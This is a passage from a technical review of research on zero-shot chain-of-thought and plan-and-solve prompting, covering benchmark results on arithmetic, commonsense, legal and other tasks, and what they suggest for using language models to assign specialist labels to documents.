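| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5 |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3 |
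| Let's think | 57.5 |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7 |
| (none: direct answering) | 17.7 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3 |

All nine encouraging triggers beat direct answering by at least 28 points, while none of the other seven beat it by more than about one. So a trigger has to lead the model to reason in steps. Wording also matters a lot, even among triggers with similar meanings. "Let's think" did 21 points worse than "Let's think step by step".

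"First," did almost as well as the best sentence, although it is a natural way to begin an explanation rather than an instruction. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) gives good evidence that triggers work through such associations. The paper studies base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no later training by reward. Making Olmo-3-7B begin its reply with a full stop, a line break and "Okay" raised its accuracy on competition mathematics from 42% to 78%.

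They then replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for a late stage of training and retrained the model. Accuracy on replies that opened with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. A similar edit, replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose", made "Think duck duck goose" about as good at eliciting reasoning as "Think step by step".

This suggests that "Let's think step by step" works because of the kind of text that followed such phrases in training. If that text was mostly worked solutions to problems, the phrase should be a good cue for arithmetic, but there is less reason to expect it to produce careful legal or medical analysis.

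### Examples borrowed from another task

The trigger sentence is the same for every task, whereas worked examples usually come from the task being solved. To see how much the source of the examples matters, Kojima and colleagues put the worked examples that Wei and colleagues had written for CommonsenseQA in front of maths problems.

On AQuA, where the maths problems are multiple choice, the borrowed examples raised accuracy from 22.4% to 31.9%, close to the 33.5% from the trigger sentence but below the 39.0% from examples suited to the task. On MultiArith, where the answer is a number, they raised it only from 17.7% to 27.0%, while the trigger sentence raised it to 78.7%. In one sample reply, the model skipped the steps and stated that Paige and her friends had earned 3 points for recycling, when the correct answer was 4.

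Kojima and colleagues conclude that a model mostly takes the answer format from its examples, since examples borrowed from another task helped more when the format matched. This fits the earlier finding that replacing half the text of the examples barely hurt strong models.

### Choosing the sentence on the test questions

MultiArith is a single file of 600 questions. The comparison of triggers used the same 600 questions as the headline result, so 78.7% is the best of 16 scores on the test set. The highest of several scores is usually partly due to luck, so the winning sentence would probably do slightly worse on new problems. The margin of error at this score is about 3 points either way, and "First," was only 8 questions behind.

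This doesn't undermine the main finding. Luck might add a few points, but it can't explain a gain of 61, and even the weakest encouraging trigger added 28. The winning sentence also nearly quadrupled accuracy on GSM8K, which is a further check because the team reported comparing triggers only on MultiArith.

The danger of choosing a prompt by its test score is greater where gains are small, as they usually are in classification. *MYOPIA* (2026), a study of image classification, tested ten paraphrases of one zero-shot instruction. On a set of traffic signs, the prompt used for the study's main results scored highest of the ten for all three models compared. GPT-4o scored 71.1% with that prompt and averaged 59.7% across the ten. A researcher who tried ten prompts on the test set and published only the best could report a gain of about 11 points from paraphrasing alone.

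The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of labelled texts and score it once on another. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), one model proposed new trigger sentences and another tried them on GSM8K training questions. Accuracy on those questions was 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem", 78.2% with "Let's do the math!" and 80.2% with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." Sentences that a person would consider interchangeable differed by almost 20 points. Choosing a zero-shot prompt well therefore still requires labelled examples, and for specialist categories experts have to label them.

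### The same sentence on later models

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, added the 2022 zero-shot chain-of-thought sentence to 750 questions that they had checked by hand, 150 from each of five reasoning benchmarks. Across six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the average gain was zero. The largest gain on any benchmark, 2.8 points on arithmetic questions, was not statistically significant. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters lost 11 points on StrategyQA.

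In the baseline, these models could explain their answers, and some did. GPT-4o's replies averaged 531 characters without the sentence and 931 with it. The study therefore measures what the sentence adds to a model's usual reply, which may already contain steps, more than it measures the difference between writing steps and writing none. Even so, GPT-3.5, which often gave short answers, also showed no gain.

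Results on multiple-choice questions have been mixed. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods that included a small experiment, found that plain zero-shot prompts beat every zero-shot CoT variant tested, while few-shot CoT did best. In *Effectiveness of Zero-shot-CoT in Japanese Prompts* (2025), adding the sentence generally lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini on exam questions from many subjects.

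Preet and colleagues did find a gain, using a stricter baseline that asked for only the answer letter. A nearly identical sentence ("Let me think step by step") raised the average accuracy of eight models without built-in reasoning from 48.3% to 52.7% on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Asking the model to reason as a reliability engineer, or to reason inductively, did about as well, so the exact wording mattered much less than it had in 2022. Four models that reason before answering by default scored 70.8% without the sentence and 70.7% with it.

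## Plan-and-solve prompting: asking for a plan first

With the prompt "Let's think step by step", the model chooses its own steps and can skip a necessary one. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, tried to prevent this by asking the model for a plan before the solution. The method needs no worked examples, and later papers often use it as a baseline.

### Three kinds of error

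Wang and colleagues began with the mistakes of zero-shot CoT. They gave GPT-3 a random sample of 100 GSM8K problems with the step-by-step sentence, and it got 46 wrong. They sorted the wrong answers into three types:

- Calculation errors (7 problems), where the method is right but the arithmetic is wrong.
- Missing-step errors (12 problems), where the model skips an intermediate step, which is more likely when a problem needs many of them.
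- Semantic misunderstanding (27 problems), where the model misreads the problem or writes steps that do not fit together. LaMDA's mistake about Gretchen's gold and silver coins was of this type.

### The PS and PS+ prompts

Plan-and-solve (PS) prompting is meant to keep the model from skipping reasoning steps. It keeps the two calls of zero-shot CoT and changes only the trigger sentence. The new trigger begins "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem", followed by an instruction to carry out the plan step by step.

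PS+ adds more detailed instructions, each meant to prevent a particular error.

| Instruction | Error it targets |
|---|---|
| Make a plan, then carry it out | Missing steps |
| "extract relevant variables and their corresponding numerals" | Missing steps, because a model that overlooks a quantity will probably skip the step that uses it |
| "calculate intermediate variables" | Missing or unhelpful steps |
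| "pay attention to correct numerical calculation and commonsense" | Calculation errors |

Neither prompt does much about semantic misunderstanding, the largest group. Both tell the model to understand the problem first, but not how.

One sample problem concerns a dance class of 20 students. Of these, 20% take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The question is what percentage of the class takes hip-hop. With the PS+ prompt, GPT-3 listed the given numbers and wrote a five-step plan, whose second step was to work out how many students remain after the contemporary dancers. It then calculated 4 contemporary dancers, 16 remaining students, 4 jazz dancers and 12 hip-hop dancers, and answered 60%. A model that skipped the second step would take 25% of all 20 students and get 55%.

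### Results on arithmetic

Wang and colleagues used text-davinci-003, a newer version of GPT-3 than Kojima and colleagues had used. The table gives its accuracy in per cent on six sets of word problems. The few-shot prompts had eight worked examples, except the AQuA prompt, which had four.

| Test | Zero-shot CoT | PS | PS+ | Few-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.4 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 58.4 |
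| MultiArith | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 93.6 |
| AQuA | 38.9 | 42.5 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| SVAMP | 69.9 | 72.0 | 75.7 | 80.3 |
| AddSub | 85.3 | 88.1 | 92.2 | 91.6 |
| SingleEq | 88.1 | 89.2 | 94.7 | 93.5 |
| Average | 70.4 | 72.9 | 76.7 | 77.6 |

Asking for a plan added 2.5 points on average, and the detailed instructions added nearly 4 more. PS+ came within a point of few-shot CoT without needing any worked examples. It also beat the 73.5% average of a zero-shot method in which the model writes a Python program and a computer runs it.

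PS+ helped least on GSM8K, whose problems take multiple steps, with a gain of 2.9 points. The gain was 6.9 points on AddSub, whose problems need only addition and subtraction. If PS+ works by preventing missing steps, it should help most on problems with many steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that GSM8K's more complex language limited the gain. Their explanation fits their error counts, since most of the GSM8K errors were misunderstandings, but it does not explain why a plan should help so much with a single subtraction.

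The plan does seem to matter, though. When the team told the model to extract the variables and solve the problem step by step, without mentioning a plan, accuracy on GSM8K was 50.5%, about 6 points below zero-shot CoT. Telling it to calculate intermediate variables as well raised accuracy to 54.8%, still below zero-shot CoT. Only the prompts that asked for a plan did better than zero-shot CoT.

### Results on commonsense questions and puzzles

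PS+ also beat zero-shot CoT on two sets of commonsense questions and two symbolic puzzles.

| Test | Zero-shot CoT | PS+ | Few-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 65.2 | 71.9 | 78.3 |
| StrategyQA | 63.8 | 65.4 | 71.2 |
| Last letters | 64.8 | 75.2 | 70.6 |
| Coin Flip | 96.8 | 99.6 | 100.0 |

Wang and colleagues did not test direct answering on any of these tasks, so the table cannot show whether PS+ beats it. There is reason to doubt that it does on CommonsenseQA. Kojima and colleagues had found that the step-by-step sentence lowered an older GPT-3's accuracy there by 4 to 9 points, depending on the extraction phrase. PS+ beat zero-shot CoT by 6.7 points on the newer model, so it may only have made up for a similar loss.

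Wang and colleagues print two CommonsenseQA replies, and neither contains a plan. One question asks for a place that has a bench nestled in trees. GPT-3 restated the question, listed the five options, named the state park as the answer, and only then explained that state parks have trees and benches. The other reply, about where a fire extinguisher is a good idea but not required, has the same structure. In both, the reasons come too late to affect the choice. If these replies are typical, PS+ may have improved accuracy on CommonsenseQA by bringing the model closer to direct answering.

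The model used the method better on a StrategyQA question that asked whether the Mona Lisa is in the same museum as the Venus de Milo. It wrote down that each is in the Louvre, planned to compare the locations, and answered yes. The question depends on two facts that the model can recall separately, like the questions about whether a sports sentence is plausible. But the gain on StrategyQA as a whole was only 1.6 points.

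### What a fall from 46 errors to 39 can show

Wang and colleagues ran the same 100 GSM8K problems with all three prompts and counted the errors of each type.

| Error type | Zero-shot CoT | PS | PS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Missing step | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Semantic misunderstanding | 27 | 26 | 27 |
| All wrong answers | 46 | 43 | 39 |

As the design of the prompts would predict, missing steps fell most, calculation errors fell a little and misunderstandings stayed the same. But the total fell by only seven problems, and Wang and colleagues do not report how many changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If PS+ fixed seven problems and got no new ones wrong, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If it fixed 14 and introduced seven new errors, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in five even between two equally good prompts.

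The sample seems to have overstated the improvement from PS+. On all 1,319 problems in the full test set, the share of wrong answers fell by 2.9 points, from 43.6% to 40.7%, compared with 7 points in the sample. The breakdown by error type is weak evidence that each added instruction worked as intended, because it rests on only five fewer missing-step errors and two fewer calculation errors.

The number of misunderstandings is more informative because it is large and did not change. Even if PS+ had removed every calculation and missing-step error, the model would still have got 27 of the 100 problems wrong. Wang and colleagues list these remaining misunderstandings as a limitation of their method and attribute them to the model's limited ability.

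None of these problems involved labelling documents, so applying the results to classification is an inference. Misreading a word problem resembles misreading a judge's paragraph or misunderstanding what a category covers. If the resemblance holds, asking for a plan will help less with expert labelling than with word problems, because labelling offers few chances to make the errors that PS+ reduced.

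### Planning compared with voting

Self-consistency is another way to improve a zero-shot prompt. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its word choice, and the most common answer is kept. Wang and colleagues tried this with ten answers per problem.

| Prompt | GSM8K, one answer | GSM8K, vote of ten | SVAMP, one answer | SVAMP, vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
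| Zero-shot CoT | 56.4 | 70.7 | 69.9 | 81.7 |
| PS+ | 59.3 | 73.7 | 75.7 | 84.4 |

On GSM8K, voting added about 14 points to either prompt, while planning added 3 points with or without voting. On SVAMP, the gain from planning shrank from 5.8 points to 2.7 with voting, so voting fixed some of the same errors. Voting generates about ten times as much text, while planning adds very little, so a 3-point gain from planning was still worthwhile.

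Voting may be less useful for labels than these numbers suggest. Wrong answers to a word problem tend to be scattered over many numbers, so the correct answer can win with a minority of the votes. With three labels, the wrong votes can be split between only two answers, and a model that consistently misreads a passage will give the same wrong label ten times.

### The best of several wordings

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues list every trigger wording they tried on each test. The PS+ score they report for each test is the highest on that test's list. The first wording listed for each arithmetic test is the plain PS prompt.

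| Test | Wordings tried | Lowest score | Reported PS+ score | Zero-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 56.4 |
| MultiArith | 4 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 83.8 |
| AQuA | 4 | 42.5 | 46.0 | 38.9 |
| SVAMP | 3 | 72.0 | 75.7 | 69.9 |
| AddSub | 3 | 87.3 | 92.2 | 85.3 |
| SingleEq | 2 | 92.3 | 94.7 | 88.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 2 | 67.4 | 71.9 | 65.2 |
| StrategyQA | 3 | 61.5 | 65.4 | 63.8 |
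| Last letters | 1 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 64.8 |
| Coin Flip | 6 | 70.6 | 99.6 | 96.8 |

The team chose these wordings by their scores on the same questions that produced the main results, while zero-shot CoT used one fixed sentence throughout. The comparison therefore favours PS+, by an amount that varies from test to test.

Every wording that asked for a plan beat "Let's think step by step" on all six arithmetic tests. Using the worst PS+ wording for each test gives an average of 74.6%, about 4 points above zero-shot CoT, compared with about 6 points for the best wording. The worst wordings also leave PS+ 3 points behind few-shot CoT, so its near-tie with few-shot CoT depends partly on the choice of wording.

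Much of the variation between wordings looks like noise. On MultiArith, a prompt asking for a "complete plan" and "numerical" calculation scored 91.8%, while one asking for a "plan" and "numeral" calculation scored 88.3%. On AddSub, the second wording did better, scoring 92.2% against 87.8% for the first. The plain PS prompt also has two different scores on SingleEq, 89.2% in the main results and 92.3% in the appendix.

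On StrategyQA and Coin Flip, the result depends on how the prompt is worded. Two of the three wordings tested on StrategyQA did worse than zero-shot CoT, and the third did better by 1.6 points. On Coin Flip, a prompt that asked only for a complete plan and a step-by-step solution scored 70.6%, 26 points below "Let's think step by step".

The Coin Flip prompt improved as the team wrote more of the solution into it. The final version tells the model to check at every step whether the person flips the coin and which side is now up, and to take the answer from the coin's last state. People who knew how to solve the puzzle wrote this complete procedure for the model. The gain from 70.6% to 99.6% therefore shows how much a good procedure helps, but it is weak evidence about asking a model to make its own plan.

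A codebook gives a similar procedure for labelling. But while each step in the coin puzzle has an obvious answer, the hard step in applying a codebook is often making the judgement.

### Plan-and-solve on later models

Yin and Carenini (2025) make the missing comparison with an unprompted model in *Improving Language Models with Intentional Analysis*. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on the five benchmarks they used.

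| Benchmark | No added instruction | Plan-and-solve | Zero-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 67.7 | 69.1 | 68.7 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 76.9 | 79.2 | 79.0 |
| Bamboogle (questions combining two facts) | 44.8 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 56.0 | 59.3 | 61.0 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38.7 | 47.4 | 47.0 |
| Average | 56.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 |

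On average, plan-and-solve did no better than "Let's think step by step". Both beat the plain prompt by more than 3 points, but about half of that gain came from writing programs. On MMLU, where the model picks one of several options as it would in a labelling task, plan-and-solve beat the plain prompt by 1.4 points. The plain prompt did not forbid reasoning, so the gains would probably be larger against a prompt that allowed only the answer.

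With reasoning models, even the gain over zero-shot CoT on arithmetic seems to have disappeared. In *Focused Chain-of-Thought*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) tested four sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight reasoning models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their baseline prompt asked the model to reason step by step and put its answer in a box. Their plan-and-solve prompt added the PS+ instructions to it, so the comparison isolates their effect.

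Three of the tests were SVAMP, GSM-Hard (GSM8K problems with unusual, often huge numbers) and 500 harder mathematics problems. Across all four models, the PS+ instructions changed scores by −1.8 to +1.1 points and the length of replies by less than 10%. This is probably because these models already write more than a thousand tokens of reasoning on easy word problems, so asking for a plan adds little to what they already do.

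Struppek and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts was right, which could hide a small benefit. Three of the four models also scored around 99% on the harder mathematics problems, so they had almost no room to improve. Scores on GSM-Hard were around 70%, which left plenty of room, but the three larger models gained about one point each from the PS+ instructions and the smallest lost half a point.

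Some of the remaining errors on GSM-Hard again come from how the model interprets the problem. In one altered problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day and their owner bakes with 4,933,828 of them. Without the PS+ instructions, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model treated the larger number as a typo and answered $16.13.

Struppek and colleagues proposed a method that had a larger effect, cutting the length of the reasoning by half to two-thirds with similar accuracy in most cases. One call extracts the relevant facts and the question into a short list, and a second call solves the problem from that list without seeing the original text. The method suits word problems, where a few numbers carry all the information. It would be riskier for a court opinion, where the evidence for a label may lie in wording that the extraction step discards.

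### Plan-first prompts on specialist labels

Few studies have tested plan-and-solve on labels that need expertise, and those studies are small. In *QuiLL*, Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, whether real code was vulnerable to attack. They used 30 snippets, made up of the vulnerable and repaired versions of code for 15 known vulnerabilities in projects such as Linux.

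Plan-and-solve scored highest overall in a comparison with a plain prompt, zero-shot CoT, and a prompt that split the task into fixed steps, mainly because of its results with GPT-4 and Llama 3. The reported average benefit of the two more structured prompts, plan-and-solve and the fixed steps, was 6–10%.

This is the most encouraging result for planning on a specialist label, and the task suits the method. Someone checking code can look at how it validates input, then at how it handles memory, and each check can turn up a specific fault. But the score does not measure labels alone. It is

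score = 0.6 × (1 if the label is right, otherwise 0) + 0.4 × similarity,

where similarity compares the model's explanation with a reference explanation. On one snippet, Llama 3 and Google's Gemini both gave the right label, but Llama 3 scored 0.74 and Gemini 0.89 because Gemini's explanation was closer to the reference. A prompt could therefore raise the score by improving the explanations without correcting a single label.

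GPT-4, the best model, gave a correct label with correct reasoning in only 22% of cases without examples. Adding similar vulnerabilities and their fixes, retrieved from a database, to the prompt raised that to 32.8%. Safdar and colleagues report a benefit of 4–22% from these examples across the five models, so for some models relevant examples helped at least as much as a better-structured prompt.

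The less encouraging test used health insurance appeals in the United States, where insurers often have to approve a treatment in advance and patients can appeal a refusal. In *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, Seck (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash decide 11 such appeals by choosing one of four labels: overturn the refusal, uphold it, overturn part of it, or send the case back because of a procedural fault. The plan-and-solve version used one call to write a plan, including a decision tree for choosing the label, and another to carry it out.

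Seck reports 5 correct labels out of 11 for plan-and-solve, although the case-by-case results show only 4. The model chose "overturn" in nine cases and was right in three. In one case, the refusal was correct because the patient had not completed the required drug treatment. The model wrote about 19,000 characters of analysis and correctly found that the patient did not meet the criteria, but then overturned the refusal.

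Seck concludes that the model leans towards approving appeals and that planning cannot correct this, because the bias acts when the model commits to a label. Eleven cases are too few to establish this, and Seck picked them to expose weaknesses that a system Seck designed was meant to fix. Seck also did not test direct answering, so it is unclear whether planning helped, hurt or made no difference.

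In the drug treatment appeal, the plan contained what the model needed to get the label right. The last step was as simple as dividing 12 by 20 at the end of the dance-class problem, since unmet criteria with no procedural fault and no overriding regulation mean that the refusal stands. The model still got it wrong. Where the rules for a label are this explicit, it may be safer to have the model answer each question in the decision tree and let a program work out the label from the answers. That will not help with a category like "grand", for which nobody has written such a tree.

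## Where writing out steps helps: a review of 110 papers and a 2025 retest

In the experiments described so far, written steps greatly raised scores on word problems and puzzles but did little good, and sometimes harm, when a model had to choose one of several options. But each team tested its own method on about a dozen benchmarks at most. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) checked the pattern on a much larger scale by pooling other researchers' published results and then running their own tests.

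### Results from 110 papers

The team searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, one on machine learning and two on language processing. Of these, 516 mentioned chain of thought at least twice, and 110 compared it with direct answering on the same model and dataset. These 110 papers contained 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. When a paper tried several prompts, the team took the best score for each method, so that one badly worded direct prompt would not make chain of thought look better than it was. They left out systems that use external tools, as well as methods that call the model several times, such as voting.

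The researchers then sorted the tasks into 14 categories by the kind of reasoning involved, without regard to the scores. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, meaning those that a program could solve, such as sorting a list of words. It raised them by 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across these three categories, the average score rose from 45.5 without steps to 56.9 with them. Across the other 11, it rose from 56.1 to 56.8.

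Two of those 11 categories bear on labelling documents. One is text classification, which covers sorting texts by topic or sentiment and detecting hate speech or misinformation. The other, encyclopedic knowledge, covers tasks that need expert knowledge, usually with a reference text supplied. The average for the 11 also includes commonsense questions, translation and reading comprehension, so it could hide a gain or a loss in any one category. Most of the classification tasks are easier than labelling judicial reasoning, since almost anyone can tell a positive review from a negative one. The review is therefore good evidence that writing out steps seldom helps with ordinary labels, but weaker evidence about specialist ones.

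Sprague and colleagues do not count the 0.7-point gain as a success for chain of thought, because writing steps takes much more computation than writing a label. A fair test would give direct answering the same amount of computation, for example by combining answers from several prompts. The real gain may also be smaller than the published one, since researchers are more likely to publish a prompt that worked.

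### Fourteen models on 20 datasets

The team ran their own tests on 14 models, from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To keep direct prompts from giving misleading results, they adjusted the prompts and the parser until the parser failed on at most 15% of each model's replies on each dataset, and they checked that direct answers came within about the first 60 characters of a reply, which leaves almost no room for reasoning.

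The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the 14 models.

| Kind of task | Direct answering | Zero-shot CoT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic puzzles and logic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge (exam questions) | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning (harder questions in ordinary language) | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

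The same prompt can raise a model's accuracy on one task and lower it on another. When Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters wrote out steps, its accuracy rose from 18.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K but fell from 74.9% to 68.5% on CommonsenseQA. Nine of the 14 models lost accuracy on CommonsenseQA, and the average fell from 79.2% to 77.9%.

The soft reasoning tasks include reading comprehension questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Of all 20 datasets, this one is the most like reading a court opinion, because the passages are dense and the questions depend on what the writer is arguing. The models averaged 73.5% when they answered directly and 73.2% when they wrote out steps. Writing out steps raised GPT-4o's score by nearly 7 points and lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's by almost 4.

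The kind of step-by-step prompt made little difference. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had about the same average score across seven datasets with each of four zero-shot prompts, including plan-and-solve. Worked examples changed the size of some gains but, with one exception described below, not which datasets benefited.

### The equals sign in MMLU

The 4.2-point gain on knowledge questions looks like the most promising result for specialist labels. Much of it comes from MMLU, a set of exam questions on subjects from law and medicine to mathematics, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. To find out which questions benefited, the team trained a simple classifier on the words in each question and in the model's reply. The presence of an equals sign in the question or the reply predicted the gain as well as the whole classifier did.

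About one in ten MMLU questions met this condition for GPT-4o. Writing out steps raised its accuracy by about 23 points on those questions and by 2 points on the rest. That tenth of the questions therefore accounted for 2.4 of the 4.2 points that GPT-4o gained on the whole test, or 58%.

Sprague and colleagues say that questions with an equals sign account for as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU. That is roughly the share for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but the median across models was 62%. The share was 10% for Llama 2 and 100% for the smaller Qwen 2 model. On MMLU-Pro, where about 40% of questions involve an equals sign, the share was above 80% for 12 of the 14 models.

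Subjects that sound unmathematical can still involve calculation. Business was among the three MMLU-Pro subjects where writing out steps helped both Llama 3.1 models most, and the answers to many of its questions are sums of money. Steps also raised the larger model's accuracy on medical genetics from 93% to 97%. The team read the questions behind such gains and found that they were mathematical too.

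On questions without an equals sign, 13 of the 14 models still did slightly better with steps. Sprague and colleagues looked for a feature that would predict when steps help on these questions but found none. Someone with a new set of legal or medical categories therefore can't tell from the texts whether a step-by-step prompt will help, and has to try it on passages that experts have already labelled.

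### Exceptions outside mathematics

The team also tested whether the gains outside mathematics and symbolic puzzles could be due to chance. They compared the two prompts on 13 datasets with each of the 14 models, using a significance threshold adjusted for the 182 comparisons. Writing out steps brought a significant gain in 59 comparisons, 26 of them on MMLU or MMLU-Pro. The clearest of the other gains were on StrategyQA, for ten models, and MuSR, for six.

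StrategyQA was designed to reward breaking a question into parts. Its yes/no questions depend on two or more facts, like the one about the Mona Lisa and the Venus de Milo. Writing out steps raised the average score from 68.7% to 73.0%, though GPT-4o's score fell by a point. This fits the earlier results, in which steps helped when a model could recall the facts separately and then compare them.

MuSR consists of puzzles told as short stories. In the murder mysteries, the murderer is the suspect with a motive, the means and an opportunity. Establishing each of these from the story takes some common sense, but combining them is a matter of logic. Writing out steps raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the mysteries from 70.8% to 87.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 70.4% to 85.2%.

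In another MuSR puzzle, the model has to divide work among a team. Asking for steps without an example lowered the scores of ten of the 14 models. The larger Llama 3.1 scored 89.2% with a worked example in the prompt, compared with 65.2% for steps without one. Sprague and colleagues think the last part of the procedure is hard to follow as an instruction and clearer in an example. The example did not help every model, and Qwen 2 with 72 billion parameters stayed below 60%. Still, people who want labels might copy the method when a codebook has a complicated rule for turning several findings into one label, since an example of the rule being applied may help more than a description of it.

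The published papers also contain exceptions. In MMLU's moral scenarios, for example, each question describes two actions and requires one answer that covers both, so part of the task is combining two judgments.

The most important exception for specialist labels is a two-label legal task in which the model decides whether a proposed answer to a question about US civil procedure is correct. The task takes legal knowledge, and its gain was among the ten largest outside mathematics, logic and symbolic tasks. Sprague and colleagues explain the gain by saying that the task requires substantial reasoning. That idea is much looser than symbolic calculation and could apply to almost any hard task, so it doesn't reconcile the result with the general rule. The result is a reason to test legal tasks separately.

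Other results on judgement tasks are mixed. One paper reported a large gain from written steps when a model rated the quality of dialogues, but its dataset is private. Papers on scoring essays, a similar task, found no improvement.

### Planning and carrying out the plan

To find out why writing out steps helps, the team split symbolic problems into two stages. Planning turns the text into a formal description of the problem, and execution works out the answer from that description. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and executing it gives 40.

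Some prompts instructed the model to write the plan as a short Python program, or as logical formulas for the logic tests. The model then either answered at once or worked through its plan in words. In another version, a computer ran the plan. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with these prompts and with ordinary few-shot prompts. ContextHub and FOLIO are logic tests with three possible answers.

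| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | ContextHub (simple deduction) | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 39.1 | 12.8 | 50.0 | 69.5 |
| Plan, then answer at once | 42.2 | 15.8 | 53.5 | 72.9 |
| Plan, then written steps | 94.7 | 49.7 | 65.5 | 73.9 |
| Few-shot CoT | 96.1 | 47.8 | 67.5 | 72.4 |
| Plan, then a computer runs it | 94.4 | 68.0 | 91.7 | 70.0 |

On GSM8K, a plan alone accounted for 3 points of the 57-point gain from few-shot CoT, so nearly all of the gain came from carrying out the plan in writing. The model could often plan the right calculations but could not do several in a row without writing down the results. Writing a formal plan before the steps scored within 2 points of ordinary few-shot CoT on all four tests, so the plan added nothing measurable.

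A plan sometimes helps even without written-out steps. On ContextHub, the smaller Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 23.0% to 55.8% with a plan alone. But 23% is below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, so some of the gain may come from fixing a bad baseline.

The last row shows that models execute plans poorly even when they write out the steps. On GSM-Hard, which uses very large numbers, the larger Llama solved about half the problems when it worked through its own program and 68% when a computer ran the program. Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain of thought is a poor but universal substitute for a proper solver.

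On FOLIO, the solver did no better than direct answering. FOLIO's problems are written in fairly natural English, which the model has to translate into formal logic. The solver could not run 17% of the larger Llama's translations, or 47% of those from Mistral, which has 7 billion parameters. No method beat direct answering by more than 5 points. One possible explanation is that execution helps less the more a task depends on interpreting ordinary language.

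This experiment tests plan-and-solve prompting only indirectly, because that method asks for a plan in plain words, which is easier to write than a working program. But the experiment offers an explanation for the small gains from planning on word problems. The model mostly lacked a way to carry out the calculations, and "Let's think step by step" already provided one.

### What this predicts for labels

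Some specialist labels involve a calculation. The standard American diagnostic manual requires at least five of nine listed symptoms within the same two weeks for a diagnosis of major depression, and one of the five must be low mood or loss of interest. A model that answers at once has to find the symptoms, count them and check the extra condition without writing anything down. Writing out each symptom first gives it intermediate results to build on, so it should help, as it did with the murder mysteries.

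Assigning the label "grand" is different because the last step is the judgement itself, which leaves nothing to calculate. If most of the gain from chain of thought comes from execution, writing out steps should change accuracy on this label by a few points at most, in either direction.

This prediction is uncertain for two reasons. First, writing about a passage may draw the model's attention to a sentence it would otherwise have given little weight, and the legal task above shows that a gain on an expert label is possible. Second, the split into planning and execution came from problems with formal answers, and nobody has shown that judgement divides the same way.

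### The Wharton retest

Sprague and colleagues' tests included GPQA, a set of very hard four-option science questions written by specialists, but its scores are unusable. All 14 models scored between 18% and 28%, whether or not they wrote out steps, and guessing gives 25%. The test set-up was probably faulty, because it is hard to believe that Claude 3.5 Sonnet knew nothing about any of the questions.

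Researchers at the Wharton School in Pennsylvania used a harder selection from the same source, 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry at PhD level. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, compared three conditions:

- "Direct" told the model to give the answer without any explanation or thinking.
- "Step by step" added the sentence "Think step by step."
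- "Default" added no instruction at all.

The 2025 retest ran each question 25 times per condition on each model, producing 4,950 answers per model and condition. Most studies run each question once, which can't show whether the model would give the same answer again.

For models without built-in reasoning, writing out steps usually improved average accuracy over the direct prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 13.5 points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11.7 and GPT-4o-mini 4.4, though GPT-4o-mini's gain could be due to chance. Claude's gain supports the suspicion about the earlier GPQA scores. These gains are larger than those on most tests outside mathematics, but they are consistent with the earlier pattern because physics and chemistry questions at this level often involve calculation.

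Besides average accuracy, Meincke and colleagues counted the questions that a model answered correctly all 25 times. On this measure, writing out steps raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 10.1 points and made no significant difference to GPT-4o's. The other models did worse with steps, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell by 17.2 points.

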